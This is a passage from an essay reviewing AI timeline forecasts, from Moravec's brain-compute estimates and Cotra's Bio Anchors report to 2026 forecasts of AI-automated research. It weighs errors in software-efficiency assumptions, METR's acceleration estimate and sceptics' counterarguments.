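Cotra argued that AI did not follow when supercomputers reached Moravec's brain estimate because Moravec had counted the computing needed to run a mind but not to train one. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky accepted this point but thought the deeper mistake was to assume that an AI would use computing as a brain does. He thought Cotra had made the same assumption about training. Gradient descent is a different process from childhood or evolution, so he saw no reason for it to need a similar number of operations.

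He was also dissatisfied with Cotra's allowance for better methods. If better methods halve the computing needed every two or three years, he argued, then a network built with the techniques of 2017, before transformers, should match the language model GPT-2 with about twice the computing, and a Go program built with the techniques of 2006 should reach professional level with 8 to 16 times the computing of AlphaGo. He found both implausible. He expected the makers of human-level AI to use a method that nobody had yet thought of, rather than a more efficient version of the existing one.

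Later measurements partly support him. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that recurrent networks would need about 77 times as much computing as transformers at 2017 budgets, which is far above a factor of two. But the factor is still finite, as Cotra's approach requires. Her general answer was that enough computing can solve any problem by brute force, so knowing what one is doing means needing less computing. This is true in principle, but it helps with forecasting only if the savings arrive at a fairly steady rate.

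Alexander illustrated the worry with an imaginary Victorian scientist who wants to predict when people will travel through space. The Moon travels through space, so the scientist extrapolates the growth in the length of ships to the date when they will be as big as the Moon. This gives 2052, with convenient rounding and a wrong figure for the Moon's size. Ships really were getting longer, but spaceflight depended on rockets.

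Holden Karnofsky, who then ran Open Philanthropy, replied that computing differs from ship length, and from Yudkowsky's example of electrical power, because AI systematically improves with more computing. He added that AI had begun to manage tasks like vision and speech recognition as the computing it used came within a few orders of magnitude of the brain's. If both points had been true of power consumption, and there had been no better measure, he would have been interested in a forecast that used watts. He wanted to use the anchors as one tool for thinking about dates, without treating them as definitive.

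Karnofsky also doubted that a new kind of AI would replace neural networks by 2040. Neural networks had produced most of the breakthroughs of the previous decade, and he suspected that earlier researchers had changed methods more often because they were making less progress. His doubt has proved right so far. The leading systems of 2026 are still large neural networks trained by gradient descent, although developers have added training from feedback and long chains of reasoning.

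In 2022 Alexander decided that the report should not be ignored completely, for two reasons. A comparison by Christiano suggested that nature usually outperforms human designs by a limited factor, often a few orders of magnitude. Shulman had also argued that researchers tend to find new methods once they have the computers to try them. But Alexander was uneasy that four of the six anchors gave dates within 20 years of 2050, which was also when surveys and forecasting sites expected human-level AI. The agreement might mean that all the methods worked, or that forecasters were adjusting uncertain inputs until the answer looked reasonable.

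### Which inputs were wrong

*Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022) moved the forecast earlier, to a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050, with a median of about 2040. Cotra now thought that an AI able to automate most AI research would be transformative enough, because it would soon produce AIs that could do the rest. She also thought that training with quick feedback might be enough to produce such an AI, and neither change in her view came from a new estimate of the brain's computing power.

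Alexander returned to the report in 2026, in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. He relied on a 2025 review by John Crox, who had compared recent data from the research group Epoch AI with Tom Davidson's 2023 successor to Cotra's model. Davidson's model adds the effect of AI on AI research and gives a median of 2043. Cotra and Davidson had both been nearly right about budgets and the price of computing, but they had not accounted for companies running each training job for longer. Their big mistake was expecting methods to improve by about 30% a year, when Epoch's figure was 200%, or a factor of three.

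They had therefore expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Measured in doublings, about three quarters of the error came from software and the rest from hardware and spending. Moravec had left software out of his arithmetic, while Cotra included it but admitted spending less time on it than on any other part of the model.

She took her figure mainly from Hernandez and Brown's study of image recognition, where the operations needed to match AlexNet halved every 16 months, an improvement of about 70% a year. She then lowered it, because researchers can improve fastest on a narrow task with a clear score, and nobody had a score for transformative AI. Alexander thinks she should have raised it instead, because matching AlexNet was an easy task by 2019 and methods improve faster on tasks at the limit of what AI can do.

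In the simplified calculation above, correcting the 2.5-year halving time for methods to a threefold gain every year moves the date from 2040 to 2030. Crox also got 2030 when he put Epoch's numbers into Davidson's model. The anchors mattered much less. According to Alexander, the highest and lowest roughly cancel out, and a forecaster who kept only the anchor with feedback after hours or days would get almost the same date.

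Alexander calls the original median of the 2050s wrong, but transformative AI has not arrived, so he is comparing that forecast with later ones. Effective compute did grow much faster than Cotra expected. But if better methods help mainly at large scale, as Gundlach and colleagues found, part of the threefold yearly gain may come from growing budgets, which the model counts separately.

Alexander credits Yudkowsky with expecting earlier dates, although the new kind of AI that Yudkowsky predicted has not appeared. A reply, *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, argues that readers are still too impressed by the report's length, when they should care only about "stepwise validity and final accuracy". Neither side did very well by that standard. Cotra's steps mostly held up, but her date probably will not. Yudkowsky was probably right that the date was too late, but he gave no probabilities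 that anyone could score.

### Scoring the hardware and the AI separately

Most of the dates in this dispute have not yet arrived.

| Forecast | Hardware | Date for AI | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | 10^13 for $1,000 by 2030: early | About 2028 | One to two years left |
| Moravec, 1998–99 | 10^14 for $1,000 before 2030: on time at low precision | About 2040 | About 13 years left |
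| Yudkowsky, 1999 | None | 2020 | Missed |
| Kurzweil, 2001–05 | 10^16 for $1,000 by about 2023: missed, about nine years behind | 2029 | About three years left |
| Allen and Greaves, 2011 | None | Not before 2045 | About 18 years left |
| Cotra, 2020 | Spending and prices nearly right | 50% by 2052 | Revised to about 2040 in 2022 |

Moravec's hardware forecasts were more accurate than Kurzweil's, but this is little evidence of whose AI forecast will be closer. Many forecasters now consider Kurzweil's date of 2029 for human-level AI plausible or even late. If he is right about the date, it will be because companies spent billions of dollars on training, which has already brought them to that level or close to it. The reasons he gave were wrong, since $1,000 computers are far behind the curve he projected and the software did not come from reverse engineering the brain.

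Kurzweil's test for 2029 may also turn out to be too easy. In a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, judges held five-minute typed conversations with a person and a program simultaneously. When the program was GPT-4.5, they picked it as the human 73% of the time. Kurzweil has bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a machine will pass by 2029, under rules that require hours of questioning. A machine could pass even that test without being able to do the full range of human mental work.

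Allen and Greaves's forecast for 2045 could still prove correct, but AI has already improved enormously without the science of cognition they thought it needed. Some other obstacle would have to hold AI back for another 18 years.

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, asked volunteers to check predictions from Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. They found the predictions for 2009 about evenly divided between right and wrong, but judged more than half of the 105 statements about 2019 to be false. The predictions covered many technologies, so the results are only indirect evidence about human-level AI, but they suggest that Kurzweil tends to expect things too soon, as he did with the price of computing.

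In 2012 Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 dated predictions of human-level AI and found that over a third put it 16 to 25 years in the future. Experts gave much the same dates as other people. The writer Charles Platt had joked that AI is always 30 years away, and Yudkowsky pointed out that Cotra's median, 32 years after she wrote, fitted the joke. Matthew Barnett tested Platt's figure against forecasts that AI Impacts had collected. According to Astral Codex Ten, the trend fitted it badly until he removed predictions later than 2100, after which the median forecast was 25 years away.

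Agreement among forecasters is weak evidence for their dates, because they may share a habit of naming dates about a generation ahead. The habit does not make any particular date wrong. Recent forecasts depart from this pattern, since the time left until their predicted dates has shrunk by much more than one year each year.

### Moravec's landscape of human competence

Moravec also predicted the order in which machines would match human abilities. In his 1998 paper he imagined a landscape where height shows how good people are at a task. Arithmetic and rote memorisation are in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving are in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction are the high peaks. Computing power is a flood that slowly covers the land. He wrote that the water had reached the foothills and, at the present rate, would cover the peaks within another half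 century, or by about 2048.

The picture is based on the idea that people are best at what their ancestors needed to survive. Natural selection has had hundreds of millions of years to improve movement but almost no time to improve long division, so a computer needs little power to beat us at long division but a great deal to match us at walking.

Moravec's lowlands did flood first, and Deep Blue had just won at chess. After that, progress departed from the order he predicted. Theorem proving, which he placed beside chess, took nearly 30 years longer to reach the level of leading mathematicians. In a passage quoted in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel recalls that in 2023 a language model could not reliably add four-digit numbers. By the autumn of 2026, a model had solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous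 open problems in mathematics, in 88 hours. Language models could hold a fluent conversation before they could do reliable arithmetic, the reverse of Moravec's order, though ordinary computers had done arithmetic for decades.

Conversation is only part of social interaction, which also includes reading faces, earning trust and working with the same people for years. But typed conversation came much earlier than it should have if social interaction is a peak. Moravec was more accurate about the other two peaks, movement and manual work. No robot yet matches an ordinary person's range in either, although machines now do mathematics that very few people can follow.

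Training data explains much of the difference. People had already written down trillions of words, including conversations, proofs and programs, but nobody had recorded the nerve signals that people send to their hands while cooking or mending a pipe. A computer can also check a proof or run a program millions of times, while a robot handling real objects must wait for each attempt to finish. Machines have improved fastest at tasks where data is plentiful and answers are easy to check, whereas Moravec's flood has a single level for all tasks, set by computing power.

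### Forecasts at the end of 2026

Forecasts have moved earlier whatever the method. Sarma and colleagues report that prediction markets and models based on computing trends now have central estimates in the 2030s. The expert survey's median of 2047 was 13 years earlier than the median from a survey a year before. Sarma and colleagues regard agreement between independent methods as a stronger signal than any one forecast, but warn that all the methods have serious limitations.

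The AI Futures Project, a small research group, makes some of the most detailed forecasts. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) traces the approach from Moravec, Kurzweil and Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, through Cotra and Davidson to the group's own model. The group's forecasts still use effective compute, but the brain estimate is no longer central to them. The group explained in August 2026 that its original model used the length of the software tasks that existing AIs could complete to estimate how much effective compute an AI programmer would need. The evaluation group METR measures this length, called a *time horizon*, by how long the tasks take a skilled person.

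Forecasting from time horizons improves on Moravec's method because a forecaster can check every few months whether AI is improving as expected. Nobody could tell from a graph of chip prices how close a program was to human ability. But the forecaster still has to guess what time horizon on tasks with clear answers corresponds to doing a programmer's or researcher's whole job.

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for an AI that could replace a company's human programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group's researchers shortened their forecasts again in November, mainly because of a METR report on Anthropic. Four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks at the company and estimated that its AI was improving about twice as fast as in the past, though they would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. They guessed that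 AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration, which implies that it made progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been (2^0.8 ≈ 1.7).

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues write in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that such a speed-up by that month had less than a 4% chance even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive one. All of them now think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. They mean AI good enough that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than have the world's best human researchers without AI. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

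They reached these dates in several ways. Extending the recent improvement in AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing what to try, gives a superhuman researcher in the second half of 2027. Extending employees' own reports of how much AI helps them gives mid-2028. When they kept only the runs of their main model that matched METR's speed-up, the median was February 2027. These methods use much of the same evidence from one company, so they are not independent.

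Others moved in the same direction but not as far. Nextgov/FCW reported in November 2026 that Sentinel, a forecasting group, had brought its date for superhuman AI forward from 2031 to about 2028. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Alexander gives AI that can do 90% of knowledge work a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, written in February 2026, shows that a model with far fewer parts than the AI Futures Project's gives fairly similar results.

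Cotra, who now works at METR, has also kept finding her forecasts too slow. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), she writes that her January predictions about software for the whole year already looked much too conservative some weeks later. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that by November she thought some evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year", but that she wanted much more concrete evidence. Anthropic had removed the most important data from METR's report, saying it could help competitors, so outsiders cannot check the central estimate.

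### Sceptics of 2027

In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) first endorsed METR's findings and then changed his mind about what they imply. He points out that faster AI research is weak evidence that the resulting systems will master every other field. Data from those fields may be slow to collect. In 1998, Hanson raised the same problem with Moravec's forecast.

Tadepalli also suspects that Anthropic gave its researchers more compute for experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration in late 2025, but not faster growth in experimental compute. A company has good reason to buy more compute for its researchers when they become more productive. Using a model by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, Tadepalli calculates that doubling experimental compute relative to its trend would make overall progress 1.24 times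 as fast.

He also disputes the claim that AI makes researchers many times faster. He calculates that if it made them seven times faster, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best AI models. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, the median researcher said they would give up 40% of the team's staff, or 30% of its computing, to keep the newest models instead of going back to an older one. Tadepalli calculates that these answers imply a factor of only about 1.3, which would speed up overall progress by 10 to 12%.

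Together these two effects give a speed-up of 1.24 × 1.12, or about 1.4, which is within the range METR considered possible but well below its central estimate of two. Tadepalli's argument therefore makes a smaller speed-up believable but doesn't fully explain the one METR reported. He thinks AI probably helps more than the OpenAI survey implies, and that survey concerns a different company.

The technology writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that time horizons from benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do, because a benchmark needs tasks that a computer can score. Records from inside OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter tasks in real research than benchmarks suggest. From June to October 2026, the length of task that OpenAI's systems completed 80% of the time also grew far more slowly than the forecasts implied. This is direct evidence about the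 work that the forecasts concern, though Naam had little data from Anthropic, where METR found the acceleration.

### If growth in computing slowed

In the corrected version of Cotra's model, physical computing grows 3.6-fold a year and better methods multiply its effect by three each year. Suppose that at these rates the required training becomes affordable in mid-2030, three and a half years from now. The table shows what happens if growth in computing slows immediately.

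| Yearly growth in physical computing | Methods still improve threefold a year | Methods slow down in proportion |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6-fold, as now | 2030 | 2030 |
| 1.9-fold, half as many doublings | 2031 | 2033 |
| None | 2034 | Never |

The last column is an extreme case, since researchers would still have ideas if their computers stopped improving. But if many ideas help only at large scale, or if people need big experiments to find them, the right answer is between the two columns. Moravec's claim that faster hardware leads to better software therefore still affects the dates, even in a model that counts software separately.

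A slowdown would have less effect on the AI Futures Project's forecast for 2027, because companies have presumably already built or ordered most of the computers they will use by then. A slowdown would matter more if 2027 passes without a superhuman AI researcher. One of the group's forecasters explained in a comment on the group's blog that they project slower growth in computing and research staff in later years, which spreads the later part of their forecast over more years. In METR's simpler model, more than 99% of AI research is automated by 2035, but only if computing and methods keep improving at their current rates. Alexander mentions a worldwide shortage of computing around 2028 as one reason his own dates might be too early. Sentinel has not published a formula for its date, so readers can't calculate how far a slowdown would move it.

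Sceptics who stress diminishing returns would expect the longest delay. Noahpinion summarises their argument that each further acceleration will take exponentially more computing and money, so progress would slow soon after their supply did. Similarly, if Tadepalli is right that extra experimental compute caused much of Anthropic's speed-up, the company's progress should fall back towards the old rate once its computing stops growing. If METR is right that AI caused most of the speed-up, Anthropic could keep more of its pace by having AI choose and run better experiments on the machines it already has.
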